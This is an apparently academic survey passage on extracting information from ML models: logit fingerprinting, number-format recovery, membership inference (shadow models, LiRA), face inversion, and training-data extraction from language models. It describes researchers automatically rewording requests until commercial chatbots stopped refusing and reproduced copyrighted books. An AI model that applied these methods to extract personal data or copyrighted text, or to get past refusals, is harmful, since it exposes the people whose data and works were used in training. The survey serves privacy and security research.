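Customers can use the output space to find out what a provider has changed. If the logits for a prompt change but the output space stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the output space also changes, the provider has altered the last layer. An auditor can also check whether a company is selling someone else's open model under its own name. A matching output space is strong evidence of this, but the company can avoid a match by slightly retraining the last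 layer.

In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) propose a way to recognise such altered copies. They fine-tuned Gemma, an open model with a width of 2,048, using LoRA, which changes each affected weight matrix in only a few directions. Most of the altered model's output space therefore overlaps with the original's. They count the extra dimensions needed to contain both spaces, and treat a number far below the width as evidence of copying. They report that this method recognised the fine-tuned copies.

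An output can fit a model's space without having come from that model. For example, anyone who has recovered the toy model's rules can invent a valid output such as (7, 1, 8, 6). Finlayson and colleagues (2025) therefore propose also checking whether an output lies on the model's ellipsoid. A forger would have to find the ellipsoid first, and the difficulty of doing so protects the signature.

Outputs can identify a model even without probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, studied interfaces that rank tokens by likelihood without giving scores. They trained Pythia-70M for one extra step, changing no weight by more than 0.00012. The new model could not produce any of the complete rankings they had collected from the original. Complete rankings also reveal an approximate copy of the last layer, but short lists of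 the most likely tokens do not.

### Recovering the number format

Logprobs can also reveal the number format of a model's logits. Formats differ in how finely they space the values they can represent. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and about 0.008 apart in BF16, which uses 16. BF16 saves memory and computing time.

If a model computes its logits in BF16, they all fall on this coarse grid of values. The logprobs generally do not, because softmax subtracts the same higher-precision constant from every logit. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, recover the format by searching for a constant that puts every logprob back on the grid when added to it.

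Suppose a simplified format can represent only multiples of 0.25, and the logits are 2.25, 1.5 and 0.25. Log-softmax subtracts 2.7248 from each, giving logprobs of −0.4748, −1.2248 and −2.4748. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 2.7248 to each makes all three multiples again. With logits of 2.31, 1.48 and 0.22, no constant would work, because the gaps between them are not multiples of 0.25.

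Real formats are only slightly harder to test. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 possible values, so the attacker tries each of them as the first token's logit. Each guess implies a constant, which the attacker adds to the other 19 logprobs. If all the results are values the format can represent, allowing for small rounding errors, the format fits. Twenty values are very unlikely to all match by chance. The attacker tests formats from coarsest to finest, and the method returns FP32 if no coarser format fits.

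Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32. These results describe the models as they were served during the tests, and providers can change the format at any time.

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones, because the attacker reports BF16 only after finding a constant that fits, and reports FP32 whenever every coarser format fails. If a provider computes logits in BF16 and then adjusts them in 32-bit arithmetic before softmax, for example by applying a penalty to repeated words, the method will wrongly report FP32. A single set of logprobs may also be too little to distinguish two similar 8-bit formats.

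A provider can defeat the method by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. The method also does not reveal the number format used in training or in the model's other layers. It needs several logprobs for the same text position, which many services do not return. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, could return between 5 and 20 logprobs per position.

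### What the information is worth

A competitor would probably care about the width mainly as a clue to the number of parameters. As *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) explains, the number of parameters largely determines how much memory and computing power a model needs, and so affects its price and speed. Knowing this number also helps a competitor judge whether a rival's better results come from better methods or from a larger model.

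A model's width is only a rough guide to its number of parameters, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that a model with a width of 4,096 usually has about 7 billion parameters. They added that gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

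Competitors can also estimate a model's size from its text alone, even if its developer keeps the width secret. Larger models can store more obscure facts, so Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models of known size on such facts and fitted a formula linking accuracy to parameter count. When each model was left out of the fit in turn and its size predicted, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

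Later restrictions on API access have made a model's width harder to measure. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed more than 200 billion tokens to estimate width for models with billions of parameters, and their estimates were off by 23% on average.

The number format is even less useful to a competitor, since BF16 is a common choice. Customers may have more use for it. If a provider switches to a format that is cheaper to run without telling them, they can detect the change from the logprobs and then check whether the answers have got worse.

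The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million parameters (a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens times a width of 4,096), or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues similarly wrote in 2024 that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

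The output space is more clearly useful in later attacks, because an attacker who knows it can calculate all the logits from a small fraction of them, just as the first two determined the rest in the toy model. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues calculated that this reduces the number of queries needed for a complete output from 20,000 to about 800. Complete outputs help attackers train imitations of the model and reconstruct hidden prompts. The attacker has to map the space only once and can share the result with others.

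Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layer before last. It relies on the last layer being a single matrix multiplication, and the earlier layers also contain non-linear steps. But an attacker may be able to copy a model's behaviour without recovering those layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines tables of logits in which each row is the beginning of a text and each column a possible continuation. These tables also have an approximately low-dimensional structure, so some rows can help predict others. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn to imitate any model with this structure from its logits. The result is theoretical and assumes that the attacker can obtain nearly exact logits for any text they choose.

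## Identifying and reconstructing training records from confidence scores

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to raise the score it gives to the correct class of each training record. The trained model therefore usually scores those records higher than new records of the same kind, a tendency called overfitting. In membership inference, someone who has a record and knows its correct label submits the record to the model and treats a high score for that label as evidence that the record was in the training set.

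In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker picks a cut-off for the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, and counts records with a lower loss as members. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a score of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.1, the attacker counts the first record as a member and the second as a non-member. Choosing a cut-off is difficult when the attacker doesn't know the loss of any confirmed member.

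### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by having the attacker train imitations of the target, called shadow models. The attacker chooses their training data and so knows which records are members. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of this collection, using the same commercial service as the target if possible.
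3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and mark the answers "in" or "out".
4. Train another classifier, the attack model, to predict the mark from the confidence vector and the correct label.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give the answer to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services, without knowing what type of model either service had built. Their data included shopping histories, hospital stays in Texas and the places that people in Bangkok had visited. Half of the records they tested were members of the training set, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows results for Google's service. Precision is the share of records identified as members that really were.

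| Data | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The attack failed on the census model, which was about as accurate on new records as on its training records. It worked best on the shopping model with 100 classes, which overfitted badly and also returned 100 scores per query. Overfitting is not the only factor that affects the attack's success. On the same shopping data, Amazon's model had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than Google's, but the attack's median precision across classes was 74% on Amazon's model and 94% on Google's.

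The attacker doesn't necessarily need data similar to the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial shopping records by starting with random ones and keeping changes that raised the target's score for a chosen class. This took an average of 156 queries per record. The attack using shadow models trained on these records had a precision of 90%, but it found only 53% of the target's training records, compared with 99% when the shadow models used real data.

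### The likelihood-ratio attack

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that a simple loss threshold came close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack with less work. But a single threshold ignores how much records differ in difficulty. Any competent model may give a high score to a clear photograph of a truck, while a model may give an odd photograph a high score only if that photograph was in its training data.

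Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that low loss can mislead an attacker trying to identify training records. They trained a model on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing that a photograph was in the training set if its loss fell below a threshold was right about 60% of the time overall. But of the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were in the training set.

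Their alternative, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, makes a separate comparison for each record:

1. Train many shadow models, half with the record in their training data and half without it.
2. Ask each one for its score $p$ for the record's correct class, and transform it to $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one bell curve (a normal distribution) to the transformed scores from models trained with the record, and another to those from models trained without it.
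4. Ask the target model for its score and transform it in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio is evidence of membership.

The transformation is needed because raw scores cannot exceed 1 and tend to cluster just below it, so a bell curve fits them poorly.

Suppose the models trained with a record have transformed scores averaging 6, those trained without it average 3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The target's score is 0.9959, which transforms to 5.5. This is 0.5 from the first average and 2.5 from the second, so the ratio is

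$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.5^2/2}}{e^{-2.5^2/2}} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

The observed score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training set.

For an easier record, the averages might be 9 and 7. The same score of 0.9959 would then give a ratio of $e^{-5}$, or about 1 to 148, which is strong evidence against membership. A fixed threshold would treat the two records alike.

The example also shows why extra digits matter. Transformed scores of 5.5 and 6 correspond to raw scores of 0.9959 and 0.9975, which both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. Carlini and colleagues also found that they could calculate $\phi$ more reliably by summing the scores of all the other classes, which requires the full confidence vector, than by subtracting $p$ from 1.

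LiRA needs far more computing than comparing scores with a threshold. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, which would take about a day to train one after another at about six minutes each. They could reuse the same models for every record because each record was in half of the training sets. A version that needs less computing uses only models trained without the record and looks for unusually high scores. It was nearly as effective, and it lets the attacker train all the models before choosing which records to test.

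### Why the false-positive rate matters

Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical ones. For 0.1% of people, the first determines with certainty whether their data was in the training set, and it guesses for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably reveals whether any particular person's data was used.

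Carlini and colleagues therefore fix the false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly identified as members, at a very low level. They then measure the true-positive rate, the share of members correctly identified. The table compares three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
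|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with an attack model | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA's average accuracy is only a few points higher, but it finds many members that the other attacks cannot identify with confidence.

Low false-positive rates matter most when members are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's million residents are in a medical training set, and an attacker tests everyone. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker would wrongly identify 99,900 people as members, so 99% of the identifications would be wrong even if the attack found every member. If the attack performed as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give 84 correct identifications and 999 wrong ones. A rate of 0.001%, at which LiRA found 2.2% of members, would give 22 correct and about 10 wrong.

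People with unusual records are most at risk. Carlini and colleagues added deliberately mislabeled photographs to the training data and found them much easier to detect than ordinary ones, because a model would rarely give the wrong label a high score unless it had been trained to. They also found that LiRA could identify a hundred times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

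A model's owner can get a rough warning of membership leakage without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on test records to its loss on training records. Differential privacy mathematically limits the success of any membership attack. Returning only labels gives no such guarantee, because the model's error rate can also differ between members and non-members.

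### Reconstructing features and faces

Unlike membership inference, where the attacker already has the record, model inversion aims to recover features the attacker doesn't have. In the simplest case, only one feature is missing. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, studied decision trees that others had built from lifestyle surveys and that were hosted on BigML. The attacker knew all but one of a respondent's answers, tried each possible value for the missing one, and chose the value that best fitted what they knew.

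When this attack used only predictions on one of the surveys, about 60% of its claims that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year were wrong. BigML also let users download descriptions of some trees, including the number of training records that followed each path. With those counts, the attack produced no false positives for respondents in either survey, though it missed many who had answered yes. The attack was much less precise for people outside the training data, so publishing the counts mainly exposed the people who had taken part.

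Trying every value is impossible for a photograph with thousands of pixels, so for face recognition, Fredrikson and colleagues improved an image step by step. Each class in a face-recognition model is one person, labeled with a name or identifier. The attacker starts with a label and a blank image, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the score for that label, makes them, and repeats until the score stops improving.

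The two-feature model from the equation-solving example, with weights of 2 and −2 and an offset of −1, can serve as a recogniser of two-pixel images. The blank image (0, 0) scores 0.269. Brightening the first pixel to 0.1 raises the score to 0.310, while brightening the second by the same amount instead lowers it to 0.231. The attacker therefore brightens the first pixel, leaves the second dark, and reaches (1, 0), which scores 0.731.

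Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from three facial-recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. They showed each reconstruction to paid online workers alongside five real photographs and asked which one, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest model, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, 75% of all answers were correct. When the right person was among the five, workers identified them up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time.

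Skilled workers did even better, at close to 95%, partly because the researchers defined them as those who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right. Reconstructions from the two more complex recognisers were fainter or blurrier, and workers matched them less often.

These results came from an attacker who had the model's parameters and could calculate the best changes directly. An attacker with only query access has to estimate those changes by altering pixels and comparing scores, as in the two-pixel example. Each image had 10,304 pixels, so one step took about 20,000 queries. For the softmax model, the simplest of the three, the attack took about a minute instead of 1.4 seconds and produced images that looked identical to those made with the parameters. Attacking either of the other models this way would have taken 50 to 80 days.

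#### A likeness or a training photograph

Shokri and colleagues argue that inversion produces an average of the features that characterise a class, so a recognisable face is not necessarily a copy of a training photograph. In face recognition, all the photographs in a class show one person, so the average looks like that person. When they ran inversion on a CIFAR-10 model, where a single class covers many different aeroplanes or many different dogs, the resulting images were unrecognisable.

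They raise a similar doubt about the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues recovered from kernel logistic regression. All handwritten 1s look alike, so a recovered 1 will resemble many that were never in the training set.

The distinction matters less to the person in the photographs, since a stranger who knows only their name can still obtain a likeness. But with other kinds of data, an average may reveal much less. Inverting a model trained on many people's movements, for example, would give an average of their routes rather than anyone's actual journey.

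Later attacks reconstruct more realistic faces by using a generator, a model trained on public photographs to produce new faces. The attacker searches only among images the generator can make, which rules out the meaningless patterns that sometimes get high scores. *The Secret Revealer* reports that this improved identification accuracy on a state-of-the-art face recogniser by about 75% over earlier work. It also proves that more predictive models are more vulnerable to inversion, because they capture a closer link between a person's features and their name. Reducing overfitting, which helps against membership inference, may therefore not help against inversion.

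Identification accuracy measures whether a reconstructed face belongs to the right person, not whether the attack recovered a particular photograph. Some of the face's realistic detail comes from the public faces used to train the generator. The attacks that come closest to a training photograph start with a partly blocked copy of it and fill in the rest. The clearest cases of recovering whole training records without such help involve generative models, which can repeat training text word for word.

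### Membership inference on language models

Membership inference also works on text. A language model's loss on a document is the negative average of the logprobs it assigns to the document's tokens. An attacker can calculate this loss if the interface returns logprobs for text the attacker supplies.

Researchers often measure the success of these attacks by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but that many of those tests had a serious flaw.

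#### Tests that measured dates

The flaw was in how the researchers chose non-members. They often didn't know exactly what a model had been trained on, so they used documents written after its training data was collected. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such tests, including one that uses Wikipedia data from before 2017 as members and data from after 2023 as non-members. Anyone can tell without querying the model that an article about a 2024 election is a non-member.

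*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested this objection using classifiers with no access to the model. If members and non-members came from the same source, such a classifier could do no better than guess. On several published tests, these classifiers beat the best reported attacks, so a high AUC on those tests is no evidence that an attack detects membership. Matching the dates of the two groups may not be enough, because small differences in how researchers collect or clean the data can also reveal which group a record belongs to.

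*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by using the order of training. It takes a version of the open Pythia models saved partway through training and compares documents used in training before that point with documents used after it. It first checks that classifiers with no access to the model cannot tell the two groups apart. None of the attacks it tests has an AUC significantly above 0.5, on models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

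Shi and colleagues report better results for the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published all the training data. The researchers matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Much of this success came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other text.

Shi and colleagues did not match texts by difficulty, so differences in difficulty may also account for some of the 0.68. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) paired documents that an earlier version of the model had predicted equally well. On these pairs, attacks that used only the target model's own outputs had an AUC of at most 0.566.

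#### Stronger attacks on controlled training sets

Most of these attacks did not use shadow models, so they could have performed poorly even if membership was detectable. To test whether it was, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. When they trained the target models with the usual single pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

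Training on the same data repeatedly made members easier to detect. For one model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. LiRA's results on individual documents were unstable, since retraining with the data in a different order could change many of them.

Banaei and colleagues tested more closely what trace a single document leaves in a model. They repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had already published a model trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. The researchers could therefore compare two nearly identical models, which no real attacker could do.

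Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. In each pair, they inserted one document into the training data once, having checked that neither had appeared in earlier training. Inserting a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But documents varied so much that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic comparison identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A version that allowed for random variation within each document identified 8.8%.

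An attacker who knows the type of document could do better by setting a separate threshold for each type. With separate thresholds, the basic comparison identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. When the researchers inserted papers repeatedly, the share they could identify rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight. These last figures are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs.

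It was much easier to tell whether a model had been trained on a collection. The table shows how many matched pairs the attacker needed for an 80% chance of detecting this training at the 5% significance level, depending on the comparison model available.

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Published version from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
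| Model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Nearly identical model without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

A publisher who suspects that a company trained on its archive might therefore have a workable test, but only if it can compare the archive with similar documents known to be absent from the training data. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper, so a publisher who compared its papers with unrelated text could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

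These experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones, and the evidence on how model size affects detection is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend when they gave larger models proportionally more training data.

The risk is higher for fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on its own data, usually a much smaller set. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found these models significantly more vulnerable than models trained only on web-scale data. The company's data might consist of customer messages or medical notes, whose presence in a training set is more sensitive than that of a public web page.

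Detecting a training document is also different from getting the model to repeat it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 of which were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training document most likely to be reproduced, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

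## Training text repeated in a language model's answers

A language model can repeat its training data in an answer, so an outsider does not need to infer anything from scores. Researchers distinguish memorisation, in which a model stores particular training examples in a form it can reproduce, from extraction, which means getting the model to produce them. Successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence against it, because a different prompt might have worked.

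In the standard test, discoverable extraction, the tester splits a known training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, then gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is".

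Real attackers rarely have the training text to use as a prompt, so *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats this test's results as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the results of actual attacks as a loose lower bound.

An attack can find much less memorised text than a model contains. In an early attack on OpenAI's GPT-2, published in 2021, researchers identified by hand about 600 memorised examples from a 40-gigabyte training set. Carlini and colleagues prompted a later open model, GPT-J, with its own training data and showed that it had memorised at least 1% of that data.

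Discoverable extraction works poorly on chatbots, because their developers train them to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) describes a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched a large collection of web text. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026).

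### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues measured what affects memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They deliberately included many passages that the Pile repeats, up to about 900 times. Their percentages are therefore much higher than a random sample would give, but they show three trends:

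- **Repetition:** The share of passages they could extract rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. They could still extract some passages with only a few copies, so removing duplicates from the training data reduces leakage without ending it.
- **Model size:** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share by 19 percentage points.
- **Prompt length:** They extracted 33% of passages from the largest model with 50-token prompts and 65% with 450-token prompts.

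The researchers tested whether larger models were simply better at guessing predictable text by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had different training data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

A language model can memorise only a limited amount of text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that small models can store 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, based on training them on random sequences. If the lower figure holds for larger models, one with 6 billion parameters could store about 2.6 gigabytes, a small fraction of the Pile.

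### The chance of extracting a passage

Discoverable extraction usually relies on greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. Most services instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a passage that is missing from one answer may appear in another.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, calculate how likely this is. The chance $p$ that the model produces a given suffix of $k$ tokens is the product of each token's probability, given the prefix and the earlier tokens of the suffix:

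$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

Even a suffix of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in full. The chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample has a 1% chance of containing a training passage, 100 samples have a 63% chance of containing it at least once, and 299 have a 95% chance. The greedy answer might never contain it.

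Hayes and colleagues found a training passage whose suffix Pythia 12B reproduced with random sampling but not with greedy decoding. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were the model's top choices, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding took the wrong token there and drifted away from the training text. Random sampling reproduced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

If an interface returns logprobs for text the user supplies, someone who already has a passage can add up its logprobs and calculate $p$ from a single query, without repeated sampling. For example, 50 logprobs of −0.092 add up to −4.6, which gives a $p$ of about 0.01. An author could use this to test whether a model has memorised a book, even if the model never outputs any of it.

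An attacker who samples repeatedly needs only the prefix, so they can uncover text they have never seen. They must then work out which of the many answers is the training text. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is easy for some sensitive data, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, which an attacker can check elsewhere.

Logprobs can also shorten the search for an unknown passage. In the Pythia example, an attacker who saw the model's top two choices at each position could have tried the second choice directly instead of waiting for it to come up at random. Beam search does this systematically by following several of the most likely continuations at once.

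Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, used this method to count near-copies as well as exact ones. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and including two near-copies raised the total to 35.8%. In tests on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Their search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage, whereas a reliable estimate from sampling could require 100,000 samples.

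### Separating memorisation from good guessing

A match between an answer and a training text may be a coincidence, especially if the match is short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended.

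With 10-token suffixes, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of passages it had never seen. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A study that used short suffixes and tested only training passages would report far more memorisation than its results supported.

As in the flawed membership-inference tests, splitting articles by date doesn't guarantee that the two groups are equally predictable. Even so, the newer articles had almost no 50-token matches, which is good evidence that matches of that length rarely happen by chance.

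### Books in open-weight models

An average over a whole training set can hide the fact that a model has memorised a particular work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 individual books. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens of the text, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They then measured how much of the book was covered by 50-token passages whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

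The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on a collection that included both books.

| Model | Book | Share with $p$ of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
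| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Even models of similar size differed greatly. With a threshold of 0.1%, the researchers could extract 49.1% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B.

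Longer prompts again extracted more text. The extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published after Llama 3.1's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every suffix had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

Extracting a book this way requires already having half of it to use as prefixes, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to regenerate the Harry Potter novel from its first few words. They used beam search on Llama 3.1 70B, fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, and supplied chapter headings when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. They describe this as an extreme case that is not representative of most books they tested.

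Memorised text can also be too improbable to extract by sampling. In the July 2026 study that tested Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author. They counted passages as memorised if the model assigned them higher probabilities than any comparable new prose. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word with 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest would take more than $10^{21}$ attempts.

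### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial services give users less control than open-weight models do, and their providers add safeguards against copying. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four of these services. Their method, which needed no logprobs, was to give the model a sentence or two from the start of a book, ask it to continue, and then repeatedly ask for more.

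Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers automatically tried many variations of the request until the models complied. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
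|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that recovered the most text. In most of their experiments, they recovered no more than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the others.

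The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they tried the procedure with a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, it failed at the first step on every model. The procedure still worked on some of the services on 9 December 2025, three months after the researchers had warned the providers.

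### Personal data

Even a few tokens of personal data can do harm, which makes it a different problem from books. A private person's details may appear online only once, whereas famous books appear in many copies and their passages are often widely quoted. Because models are more likely to reproduce repeated text, private people have some protection, but no guarantee.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of the collapsed energy company's messages that is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited random sampling, the shares would rise to 9.04% and 16.07%. They also tested phone numbers that appeared several times in the Pile and found that more repetitions made them easier to extract.

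The greedy figure can also overstate the risk when someone sends only a few queries. For Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 samples per passage before 1.3% of the passages had at least an even chance of appearing. Hayes and colleagues suggest that operators choose an acceptable number of attempts based on how sensitive the data is. An operator might tolerate a common phrase appearing once in ten answers, but not a home address appearing once in 10,000.

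These tests measured whether the model reproduced 50 tokens of an email, not whether those tokens contained anything private. They also gave the model the preceding 50 tokens, whereas an attacker looking for a stranger's number would usually have to guess the surrounding words.

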